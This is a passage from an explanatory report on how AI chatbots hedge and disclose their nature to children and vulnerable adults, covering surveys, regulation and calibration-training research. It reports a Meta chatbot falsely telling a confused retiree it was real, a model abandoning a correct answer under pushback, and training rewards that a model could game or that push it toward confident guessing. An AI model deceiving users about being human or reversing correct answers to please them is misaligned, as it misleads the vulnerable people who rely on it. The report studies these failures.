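Girouard-Hallam and colleagues also describe earlier research in which young children became frustrated when a smart speaker couldn't answer and reworded the question to get a reply, while older children were more likely to move on. Rewording is a problem for a chatbot that declines to guess, because a new wording may be enough to make it answer. A six-year-old who asks three times whether a berry is safe, and gets "I don't know, ask a grown-up" twice and "yes" the third time, will probably remember the "yes". Developers should therefore test refusals with several wordings of the same question,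 including the ones children use.

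## Surveys, interviews and observations of children and vulnerable adults using AI

Many children use AI years before its makers allow them to, and those researchers have interviewed tend to call it trustworthy. Some mean only that it is friendly or does its job, so calling it trustworthy doesn't reliably show that they believe its answers. Evidence about vulnerable adults includes a few individual cases, one documented in detail.

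### How many people use AI, and for what

In October 2026, the American non-profit Common Sense Media published a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. If the survey reached about 135 children of each age, the figure for nine-year-olds could be off by 8 points by chance, but use below the minimum age is clearly common. A company that writes its chatbot's hedges for teenagers and adults therefore has many younger readers.

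Another survey covered 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), 90% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 65% in the Common Sense survey. The 65% counts only use in free time, which may explain much of the gap.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost 40% of young Brazilians used AI daily, compared with 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

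These figures count people who asked for advice, some of whom may have ignored it. They also can't separate causes from effects. Gallup found that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but its researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness led people to AI or AI affected their social lives. Either way, a lonely user may have fewer people to check an answer with.

People sometimes ask AI a question because they want comfort. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" A well-calibrated probability would be an odd reply to a frightened teenager. The chatbot could honestly say that it can't predict his mark and offer to go through the problems he finds hardest.

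### Voice assistants at home

These surveys start at age nine, so they leave out the children who have the most trouble interpreting hedges. *Hey Google, Do Unicorns Exist?* (Lovato, 2019) studied younger children by lending a smart speaker for about two weeks to each of 40 families with a child aged five to eight. The children asked 2,527 questions. The speaker transcribed about 90% of them correctly but gave a relevant answer only about half of the time. Even so, 36 of the 40 children rated it trustworthy.

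This apparent overtrust may be reasonable. Lovato measured whether answers addressed the questions, not whether they were true, and the speaker often said, "Sorry, I don't know how to help with that." A child can reasonably trust an informant that admits it can't help, as the preschoolers did in Kushnir and Koenig's experiment.

The speaker's refusals were still not very informative. It gave the same reply to a question with a simple answer, "Why do devices need to be charged?", and to one without, "How do we make friends?" It also refused questions that children had worded badly. A child couldn't tell whether the speaker had misunderstood the question, whether it lacked the answer, or whether nobody could answer. A chatbot could use a different phrase for each case.

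Naming a source didn't help much either. The speaker usually said which website an answer came from, but only one child, an eight-year-old, mentioned this, and would have preferred NASA to stargazer101.com. A seven-year-old didn't know what the website's name meant when the researcher pointed it out to him. Some parents said their children didn't understand what a website was.

An answer that an adult would take as a joke can mislead a child. When a five-year-old asked a smart speaker whether unicorns exist, it replied that there are unicorns everywhere, "even in the tech industry". The joke depends on knowing that investors call a very valuable start-up a unicorn. The girl's mother disliked the answer because it made unicorns seem real.

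The five- and six-year-olds mostly thought the smart speaker found answers the way a person would. One said, "I think she looks things up on her phone." Older children mentioned Google or websites and rated the speaker as smarter. Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, used questionnaires and interviews with Scottish children aged 6 to 11 and found that most overestimated voice assistants' intelligence. Most were also unsure whether the assistants had feelings or could act on their own. Andries and Robertson suggest that human-like features meant to build trust may lead children to overestimate how reliable the assistants are.

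Some children distinguish knowing facts from being clever. Several in Lovato's smart speaker study said they were smarter than the device because they were better at solving problems. The device mostly read out text from websites, so using it may not prepare children for a language model that can make up an answer.

Some children test a chatbot before trusting it. Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025), in *Ask Me Anything*, observed 63 American pupils in grades 1 and 6 to 8 using a chatbot about astronomy, shoes and dinosaurs for three to ten minutes. A seventh-grader who already knew how big a *T. rex* was asked the chatbot, and decided from its correct answers that she could rely on it.

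Her test was sensible but too easy, because thousands of web pages give the size of a *T. rex*. A harder test would ask about something the child knows and few other people do, such as who won the egg-and-spoon race at school last year. A chatbot that confidently names a winner is almost certainly making it up.

The researchers had told an earlier version of the chatbot to discuss only astronomy. When they asked it to name red fruits, it said it could give information only about astronomy and then listed apples, strawberries, cherries and raspberries. A child who saw this would have good reason to ignore what the chatbot said about itself.

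### What children mean by "trustworthy"

Ozturk and colleagues studied children's ideas about trust by having 115 learners build chatbots of their own. The learners could set how sure their chatbot sounded (confidence) and how openly it explained its sources and limits (transparency). These are the average settings of the finished chatbots, where 1 is low and 3 is high:

| Builders | Chatbots | Confidence | Transparency |
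|---|---|---|---|
| Second- and third-graders | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Aged 10 to 13 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| Aged 14 to 18 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Both younger groups chose more confidence and less transparency than the oldest group. This fits the laboratory evidence that young children favour confident speakers, but the groups also differed in the format and length of their programmes. The youngest turned toys into talking characters over three weeks of summer school, the middle group attended a two-day camp, and the 15 oldest took part online over six weeks. Ozturk and colleagues therefore treat the comparison between age groups as exploratory.

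The gap between the two older groups was wider among chatbots for schoolwork, where the average confidence settings were 2.69 and 2.13, so joke chatbots don't explain it.

Ten of the 34 hobby chatbots that the 10- to 13-year-olds built were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil, who had built a joke chatbot and a serious one, called both "pretty trustworthy" because "they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". Ozturk and colleagues conclude that some younger pupils judge trustworthiness by whether a chatbot fulfils its purpose. They quote only this pupil applying the idea to a deliberately wrong chatbot, so it isn't clear how common the view was.

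Unlike users, the pupil also knew how the joke chatbot would behave and could therefore rely on it. If the pupil's little sister asked it about hamsters, she wouldn't know it was working as intended.

Another pupil set the joke chatbot's confidence very high so that it would sound right even when it was wrong, and set the schoolwork chatbot's confidence to medium so that it would accept corrections. Ozturk and colleagues suggest that children may confuse sounding certain with being reliable, but this pupil understood the difference well enough to base a joke on it. The example doesn't show whether the pupil would notice misplaced confidence in a chatbot that someone else had set up.

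A high-school student liked the medium settings because the chatbot changed its answer when told it was wrong. But a chatbot that does this may also abandon a correct answer, as Claude did when Mishra questioned it about the two circles.

Children who trust a chatbot because it does its job may overestimate how well it does that job. Ozturk and colleagues had a language model rate replies from 61 of the chatbots, and only 45% adequately served the purpose the builder had written down. This figure may be too low, since a single reply can't always serve a chatbot's whole purpose. Still, the hobby chatbots built by 10- to 13-year-olds did worst.

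For the youngest children, trusting an AI could mean judging its character. A teacher recalled a pupil who said they couldn't trust a chatbot based on a story character because the character had eaten a whole picnic. The children in Lovato's study may have been making a similar judgement, since 37 of the 40 also called the speaker friendly. Asking a child "Would you feed your hamster what it says without asking anyone?" would reveal more about whether they believe an answer than asking "Is it trustworthy?"

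The building tool may also have misled pupils about what better instructions can do. If a separate model judged a pupil's instructions to be vague or inconsistent, the tool secretly replaced the chatbot's answers with plausible false ones until the instructions improved. One pupil added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check its information and said this "helped a lot", because its displayed reasoning then mentioned double-checking. Better instructions did remove the planted errors in this tool, but an ordinary chatbot can state that it is double-checking and still be wrong.

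### Whom children would ask about their health

Children seem to prefer people to chatbots for questions about their own bodies, although in several laboratory studies they preferred machines for facts about the world. Murugavel and Girouard at the University of Michigan (*Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*) asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 to choose between pairs of sources for questions about their health. The children chose a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time and over a grown-up 96% of the time, and 60% chose a grown-up over a chatbot.

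When explaining this last choice, 38% of the children mentioned how credible the source was, and 19% mentioned their relationship or comfort with a person. They recognised that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate but can't have experiences or empathise.

Two in five children would still rather ask a chatbot than a grown-up. The choice was also hypothetical, and a child with a rash at bedtime can't choose to ask a doctor. Children may ask the source they like least because it is the only one available or because the question is embarrassing. A chatbot that refers them to a doctor names someone they already trust, but a seven-year-old can reach a doctor only through an adult. A child can more easily follow "Show your mum or dad, and they can ring the doctor."

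### Older and disabled adults

The share of older Americans using AI rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to figures from AARP, an organisation for older people. Two US senators cited the figures in a letter to technology companies for the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026). Many older adults were particularly interested in using AI for health questions. The figures cover all older adults, so they give little information about those with cognitive impairment, whose difficulties may appear only when something goes wrong.

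Horwitz (2025) investigated one such case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the family's account and the chat transcript. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had had a stroke in 2017 and had begun to suffer bouts of confusion. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

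Wongbandue exchanged messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The chatbot turned the conversation romantic and proposed meeting in person. He asked repeatedly whether it was real. It answered, "I'm REAL", and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set off for the train despite his family's efforts to stop him, fell on the way and died three days later.

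Meta had disclosed in a notice at the top of the chat that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen. "AI" also appeared in small type under the persona's name, while a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared beside its picture.

Wongbandue asked the chatbot, as a careful user should when in doubt. Its answer contradicted the notice, and none of the four views of honesty would excuse it, since it was false and protected nobody. Horwitz found no company rule that the answer broke. Meta's internal standards did not restrict its chatbots from claiming to be real people. The company declined to comment on the death.

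The transcript shows that the chatbot made a false claim about itself to Wongbandue, who had told it about his stroke and his confusion. A single case can't show how often people mistake chatbots for humans, or that a true answer would have kept him at home, although his daughter thinks it probably would have. He might have fallen on any hurried walk in the dark, and a larger label might not have helped someone with his difficulties.

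The senators' letter also mentions Joe Riley, aged 75, who repeatedly delayed recommended cancer treatment after relying on AI for medical advice. That summary doesn't show whether the AI hedged its advice. Better wording might have helped if it didn't, but probably not if Riley read the hedges and disregarded them.

Disabled users may never receive a warning. The Senate Special Committee on Aging letter cites a study in which popular chatbot apps didn't work properly with blind people's assistive devices. If a screen reader skips a notice, the user doesn't know it is there. Interviews can miss such problems, especially with people with intellectual disabilities, because some may say yes to a question they haven't understood. Asking them to show what they would do after reading a chatbot's answer would be more informative.

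The letter asks companies how they check whether older and disabled users understand what AI can do and whether they can tell its replies from a person's. Companies could partly answer this by counting, in their own chat logs, how often people ask the chatbot whether it is real after seeing the notice that it is an AI.

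## Written rules for models and their operators

Meta had no rule to stop a chatbot from telling Thongbue Wongbandue that it was real. Laws in California and the European Union now require many chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and OpenAI publishes rules on how its models should express doubt. Most of these rules assume a user who is at least 13, can read a notice and knows what "I think" means.

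### OpenAI's rules on uncertainty

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The first version, from May 2024, ranked the possible results of answering a question, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The ranking works only if the listener notices the hedge. For a child who hears "I think so" as "yes", a hedged wrong answer is as bad as a confident one, so the only outcomes that matter are a right answer, no answer and a wrong answer.

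The order alone also doesn't settle when a model should guess. Suppose a company scores the five outcomes at 3, 2, 0, −2 and −6. If the model is right with probability $p$, the expected scores are

$$\text{confident: } 3p - 6(1-p) = 9p - 6 \qquad \text{hedged: } 2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2.$$

With an adult who understands hedges, the model should give no answer below 50% confidence, a hedged answer between 50% and 80%, and a confident answer above 80%. A child who misses hedges takes every answer as confident, so the model should not answer the child until it is about 67% sure. At 60%, it should give the adult a hedged answer and the child none. These scores are invented, but they show that the same ranking can require different behaviour with different listeners.

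Versions from 2025 added a rule of thumb to mention uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. This takes some account of the listener, since doubt about whether hamsters can eat grapes should affect what a child feeds one. But the rule doesn't cover how to make a five-year-old understand that doubt.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also gives each instruction a level of authority. In the October 2025 version, nobody can override root rules, and only OpenAI can change system rules. Users and developers can override user-level rules by asking explicitly. Guidelines are weaker still, since a hint in the conversation can be enough to override them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" as a guideline.

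This arrangement suits adults, who may reasonably want fewer caveats. But if a six-year-old types "just say yes or no", a model could take that as permission to drop its caveats, and the child has hardly agreed to the risk. The rule against lying can also be overridden. At its level, a toy company could instruct a model to insist that it is a real rabbit, unless a higher rule forbade it. OpenAI could prevent this with a system-level rule, and gives a user's age as an example of a reason to vary rules at that level.

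The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026 and groups its guidance under five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

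The October version of the Spec drops most of the detailed style guidance, so that style can adapt to what people prefer. Preference is the wrong test for young children, because five-year-olds tend to prefer speakers who sound sure. A model that adapted to their preferences would hedge less with the listeners who most need protection from its mistakes. However, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new Spec prohibits the model from saying what it thinks people want to hear. That rule should keep a model from changing its answer to please a child, but may not keep it from sounding too certain.

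Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the levels of authority are basically unchanged. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A rule about hedging would have the same problem if its examples covered only questions the model could answer with certainty or not at all. Useful examples would be like the hamster case, where the model is 70% sure.

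OpenAI adjusts how much its models hedge, but it makes these changes for its users as a whole. A March 2026 update to one ChatGPT model reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". An adult may find the result easier to read, but a young child may not notice any difference in how sure the model sounds.

### The Under-18 Principles

In December 2025, OpenAI added four principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). The model should put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals. It should encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, and set clear expectations. It should also treat teenagers like teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults. It should take extra care in areas including self-harm, sexual roleplay, dangerous activities, eating disorders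 and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

None of the four commitments requires ChatGPT to adjust its hedging to the user. The closest is the promise of clear expectations. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* reports that the chatbot will tailor its language to teenagers and be clearer about what it can do. But a teenager couldn't tell from a general notice like this which answers to doubt.

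The bigger gap is children under 13, who have the most trouble understanding hedged statements. The principles leave them out because OpenAI intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over, but many younger children use chatbots anyway.

OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* explains that the company estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. Users who are estimated to be under 18, or who give an age from 13 to 17, automatically get a separate version described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, its policy is to default to the under-18 experience and let adults verify their age.

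That default makes sense because an adult wrongly given the teenage version has a reason to correct the mistake, while a child wrongly given the adult version probably doesn't know about it. It also means that an eight-year-old the system recognises as young will get rules written for teenagers. Those rules should keep the child away from some dangerous material, but the child could still take "I think so" to mean "yes".

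### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes video game characters that talk only about their game, bots used only for customer service, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. The law therefore doesn't cover many of the smart speakers that young children use, but it probably covers a talking toy that remembers a child's birthday and asks about her friends.

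If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, its operator must clearly notify users that it isn't. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI even if no reasonable person would be misled. If the minor keeps talking to the chatbot, the operator must by default remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators must also tell users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

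According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft went further, requiring disclosure before any interaction began and reasonable steps to keep companies from emotionally manipulating users to hold their attention. The enacted law kept the three-hour reminder only for known minors and dropped the steps against manipulation.

The law gives no test for what would mislead a reasonable person. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), a law firm guide, suggests that companies disclose even if they expect many people to realise they aren't talking to a human. This would also protect adults such as Wongbandue, who may be easier to mislead than the law's reasonable person. The law requires extra disclosures for known minors but not for adults with dementia, even if the operator knows of their condition.

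SB 243's three-hour reminder won't help most young children much. A six-year-old who talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes a day will never reach it. And because some children prefer to ask a machine, being told "I'm an AI" might even make them trust an answer more. The law has no requirements about factual mistakes or hedges.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York had already passed a law on companion chatbots, but describes SB 243 as the first with protections specifically for young people. Washington State followed in 2026 with House Bill 2225, which takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the interval between reminders to one hour for minors. The Washington rules for minors also apply to chatbots aimed at minors, so a company that makes a toy for five-year-olds can't avoid them by not asking users' ages.

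### European law and UNICEF's guidance

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. It makes an exception where this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a description few young children fit. According to a recital, which helps courts interpret the Act but isn't binding by itself, companies should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is also meant for them. The maker of a talking toy would therefore struggle to argue that children don't need to be told. A company that officially bars young children from its chatbot could more easily argue this, even if many of them use it.

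Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or their social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The company doesn't have to intend this. A toy that used a child's trust to encourage dangerous dares could break this rule. A chatbot that said "I think so" to a child who took it to mean "yes" probably wouldn't, because failing to reword a hedge for children would be hard to call exploitation.

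In its non-binding guidance on AI and children, updated in December 2025, UNICEF asks companies to explain AI in language suited to a child's age. That is closer to what a listener needs than a bare notice that the speaker is an AI. But a company could do this on a well-written help page while its AI still gives children the same hedged answers it gives adults.

### A sample rule

A company could fill the gap with a rule such as this one, addressed to the model:

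A model should follow these rules when a user seems likely to miss a hedge and unlikely to check its answer. Good evidence includes a parent or carer saying so, a product made for young children, or a user who has just treated "I think so" as "yes". Simple writing, bad spelling or a diagnosis is not enough. If the model can't tell, and a wrong answer could cause serious harm, it should apply the rules to that answer. If it is sure enough, given the harm a mistake could do, it should answer in a short, plain sentence. Otherwise, it should say it isn't sure enough to answer, rather than guess, and name a person who can help or something the user can check. If a wrong answer could hurt someone, it should start with what the user should do now. If the user rewords the question, the model shouldn't change its decision unless it has learned something new. It must never say anything it believes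 is false, misstate how sure it is, or claim to be human or to have checked something it hasn't. It may leave out detail if what remains is still true. If it holds back a guess, it must not pretend to have none, and it must give its full estimate to any parent, carer or other adult who asks for it. In an emergency, it should give the safest instruction immediately and explain how to get help. Characters in a story may say untrue things if the user knows it is a story, but the model should leave the story if the user asks a real question. If the adult who would normally help might be the one causing harm, the model should name someone else.

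The company has to choose the threshold for "sure enough", and the squared-error calculation for listeners is one way to choose it. If a model is 70% sure and the threshold is 95%, "I'm not sure enough to answer" is true, but "I don't know" is not.

OpenAI's levels of authority suggest where each part of such a rule should go. The ban on false statements should be at system level, where neither a toy company nor a child can remove it. OpenAI could leave word choice to a guideline, since a model has to adapt its wording to the conversation.

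### Three users with the same question

Suppose three people type "my cough medicine didnt work can i have the other one". The model can't tell which medicines each person means. Some cough medicines share ingredients, so taking two could double the dose.

The first user is a seven-year-old on a children's app, and a parent has entered the child's age. The rule applies, so the model replies, "Don't take any more medicine. Show a grown-up both bottles." The reply contains no hedge that the child could miss. It also doesn't claim that the second medicine is poisonous, which might frighten the child into obeying but could be false. If the child writes "mums asleep", the model can answer, "Wake her up. It's OK to wake her about medicine." If the child has already drunk some, the emergency exception applies.

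The rule is less attractive when little is at stake. If the same child sends a photo of a bird and the model is 60% sure it is a wren, the model might say, "I'm not sure enough to tell you. Does its tail stick straight up?" The question gives the child something to look for, but the model has withheld a harmless guess that was probably right. A company might set a lower confidence threshold for birds than for medicines, or let the model offer its guess as part of a guessing game.

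The second user has no account and gives no clue to their age. The rule applies too, since a wrong answer could cause serious harm. The model could reply, "Don't take the second one yet. The two together could be too much. Who is it for, and what are the names on the bottles?" A pharmacist would ask the same things because the right dose depends on age, so the question brings up the user's age without suggesting that they sound like a child. If the answer is "me im 7", the model continues as it did with the first user.

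If the second user asks about dinosaurs instead, the rule doesn't apply and the model hedges as usual. Some young children will take the hedged answer as a yes and believe something false about dinosaurs. Avoiding that would mean treating every unidentified user as a child on every subject, which would serve adults badly.

The third user has mentioned driving a bus for 20 years and finding English hard. The possible harm justifies starting with an instruction, even though short sentences and missing apostrophes aren't evidence that someone can't understand doubt. The model might say, "Wait. Tell me the two names first. Some cough medicines have the same drug inside." If the two medicines contain different drugs and the model is 90% sure they are safe together, it can add, "They are probably safe together. I am not certain. A pharmacist can check." Each sentence makes one point, and the doubt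 is in its own sentence because the driver might miss it in a clause.

Telling the driver to ask a grown-up would be insulting and useless. But if the driver answers "Wait" with "ok i take both now", that reply is good evidence of a misunderstanding, and the full rule should apply from then on, as it would for a professor who wrote the same thing.

### Misidentification, privacy and condescension

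Any system that guesses who needs simpler answers will often be wrong. Suppose 500 of a chatbot's 10,000 users are under 13, and a system identifies 90% of these children but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 450 children and misses 50. It also flags 475 older users, so more than half of the people it flags are 13 or over.

The harm from wrongly flagging an adult depends on what happens next. Getting a shorter answer that begins with an instruction wastes a few seconds, but an adult who can't discuss a subject until they prove their age loses much more. People with dementia or limited English would be among those who find that proof hardest to provide. A rule that applies to uncertain cases should therefore require only behaviour that a wrongly flagged adult could easily tolerate.

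OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. Adults lose privacy too, because a system has to examine how they use a chatbot to tell them apart from minors. OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots*, which makes proposals to policymakers, calls for age checks that preserve privacy.

A company may also have a legal reason to avoid finding out whether a user is a minor. SB 243's duties toward minors depend on what the operator "knows", a word the law doesn't define. If a system estimates that a user is 80% likely to be nine, it isn't clear whether the operator knows that the user is a minor. Washington's approach avoids part of this problem for products aimed at children, but not for general chatbots.

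Guessing that someone has dementia is more intrusive than guessing their age because it concerns their health. A model can reduce the intrusion by responding to what happens in the conversation without saving a label. If someone asks the same question four times, it can answer patiently and suggest someone to call, without recording why. But the person loses this help whenever a new conversation starts. A carer could turn on a lasting setting, preferably with the person's agreement while they can still give it.

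Saved information can also make a model condescending. An adult who asks a chatbot to explain inflation as if they were five doesn't want their next question, about a mortgage, answered that way. Mowshowitz reports that the new Model Spec asks models to use a person's history without generalising too far from it, which is a sensible limit here. It also helps to choose wording that suits users of any age, such as "show someone you trust" rather than "ask a grown-up", which works only for a child.

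## Methods for training a model to suit its wording to the listener

Researchers have trained models to state their confidence more accurately, to choose hedges that match it, and to word answers so that a simulated listener accepts true ones and rejects false ones. None of the simulated listeners was a child. Developers could try simulating one, but if the simulated child ignores hedges, training can't improve the model's hedges. It can only change which questions the model answers, how often it is right, and when it sends the child to someone else.

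### Why ordinary training rewards confident guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For questions with known answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This encourages guessing, as most tests of models do, and gives a lucky guess the same reward as an answer the model was sure of. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which initially well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning.

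Human ratings push models the same way. Developers train a "reward model" to predict which replies people prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which reward models scored plain statements above those with phrases such as "I'm certain" and gave hedged statements negative scores.

Telling a model to hedge doesn't reliably fix this. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while assigning them different roles. When a model played a citizen addressing a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. With no role, most models used only one of these or neither. The match between the models' hedges and their accuracy also varied widely between roles. An instruction to "talk to a five-year-old" could likewise change a model's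 hedges for reasons unrelated to how likely its answers are to be correct.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues had a model state a confidence $q$ with each answer, and added a squared-error term to the reward. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

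The model scores highest on average when it chooses the answer most likely to be right and gives the actual probability that the answer is right. If that probability is 70%, the average score is 0.49 when the model gives 70% and 0.40 when it gives 100%.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the squared-error term. With the squared-error term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other scoring rules have the same problem even when combined with a reward for being right. With a logarithmic rule, an answer honestly labelled 50% confident would score about $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, which is worse than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer labelled 0% confident.

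Damani and colleagues trained a small open model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, science and maths:

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error |
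|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Reward with squared-error term | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on similar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On other questions, the error was still 21 points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. A children's chatbot that learned calibration from trivia could therefore be badly miscalibrated about pets.

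This reward also doesn't teach a model to abstain. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average when the model labels it honestly, so guessing is still better than silence if silence earns zero. A five-year-old may take in the answer but miss the "10%" label that would let an adult disregard it.

*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the squared-error term but also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) concerns a different skill despite its title, and it distinguishes that skill from a model's confidence in its answers. It reports training 12 models to produce random numbers that follow a requested distribution, typically reducing the error by a factor of two to four. This could help a chatbot pick a random animal for a guessing game, but it isn't evidence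 that the chatbot could identify which of its claims about the animal are doubtful. The training also made some models worse at arithmetic, which would matter in a homework helper.

### Matching words to internal confidence

A five-year-old can't do much with "70%", so a model also needs suitable words. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, developed a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It creates training examples in five steps:

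1. The model answers a question.
2. A program splits the answer into separate claims.
3. The program compares each claim with the model's other answers to the same question. The share that don't contradict the claim is the model's confidence in it.
4. A table converts this confidence into a hedge, such as "possible" for 40–55%, "likely" for 55–70% and "quite likely" for 70–80%.
5. Another model works the hedge into the answer.

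Suppose researchers ask a model ten times whether hamsters can eat grapes. If one answer says they can and seven of the other nine agree, that answer gets a confidence of about 78%, and the researchers reword it as "It is quite likely that hamsters can eat grapes." They then train the model on such examples so that it learns to hedge without repeating the procedure.

The faithfulness score used to measure the result is 1 when the wording always matches the model's confidence and about 0.5 when the two are unrelated. The largest model tested started at 0.52. Asking it to express uncertainty raised its score to 0.58, and the training raised it to 0.78. The model's accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

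The method doesn't need anyone to supply the right answers, so a developer could apply it to thousands of real questions from children. But a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten will learn to call it certain. Its wording then satisfies the speaker view of honesty, because it matches the model's confidence, but still misleads listeners.

Some of the hedged answers would also confuse a child. When asked who directed a film, the trained model could name someone and say it was "almost impossible" that this person had directed it. On one set of obscure questions, it called more than half of its answers impossible or almost impossible. A child who remembers only the name will have learned an answer that the model rated very unlikely. Developers could replace all answers below some level of confidence with "I'm not sure enough to say."

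Eikema and colleagues got slightly better results when they switched to a different set of hedges, so developers could probably use a table based on how children interpret hedges, though someone would first have to make one. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) did something similar for adults in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They paid online workers to rate how confident 10,000 sentences sounded, with five workers per sentence. They then trained a small program to predict the ratings and used the data to train a language model to hedge better.

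Their procedure would need one major change for children, a different way to exclude careless raters. Tao and colleagues rejected people whose ratings were far from the experts', such as someone who gave "I guess the answer is..." 99 out of 100, and dropped individual ratings that were far from the average. A five-year-old who hears "I guess" as "yes" might also give it 99, so this filtering would remove the children the table is meant to help. Researchers could check children's attention with unrelated questions instead.

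*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a model's answers without changing the model itself. The system estimates how likely an answer is to be right, corrects the estimate using past results, and looks up hedges that convey that level of confidence. Another model then rewrites the answer with those hedges. For each hedge, the list records the average confidence readers take it to convey and how much they disagree. Recording the disagreement would be useful for families, because "I think so" may mean 70% to a parent and 95% to a child.

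Yeh and colleagues report that rewriting reduced calibration error by up to 58%. However, the "readers" were three language models that also rated the phrases in the list, so the result partly shows that the system works for the raters it was built around. They did check the models' ratings against human ratings from Tao and colleagues. They suggest adapting the ratings to particular audiences but haven't done so.

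### Putting a listener in the loop

The methods above treat a hedge's meaning as fixed. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained a model on what a listener did with its answers. A speaker model answered each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. A second model played a listener who didn't know the answer and decided whether to accept each reply. The researchers blanked out the answer itself so that the listener had to judge by how sure the speaker sounded. They ranked the outcomes from best to worst:

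1. a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong one that the listener rejects
2. a right answer that the listener rejects
3. a wrong answer that the listener accepts

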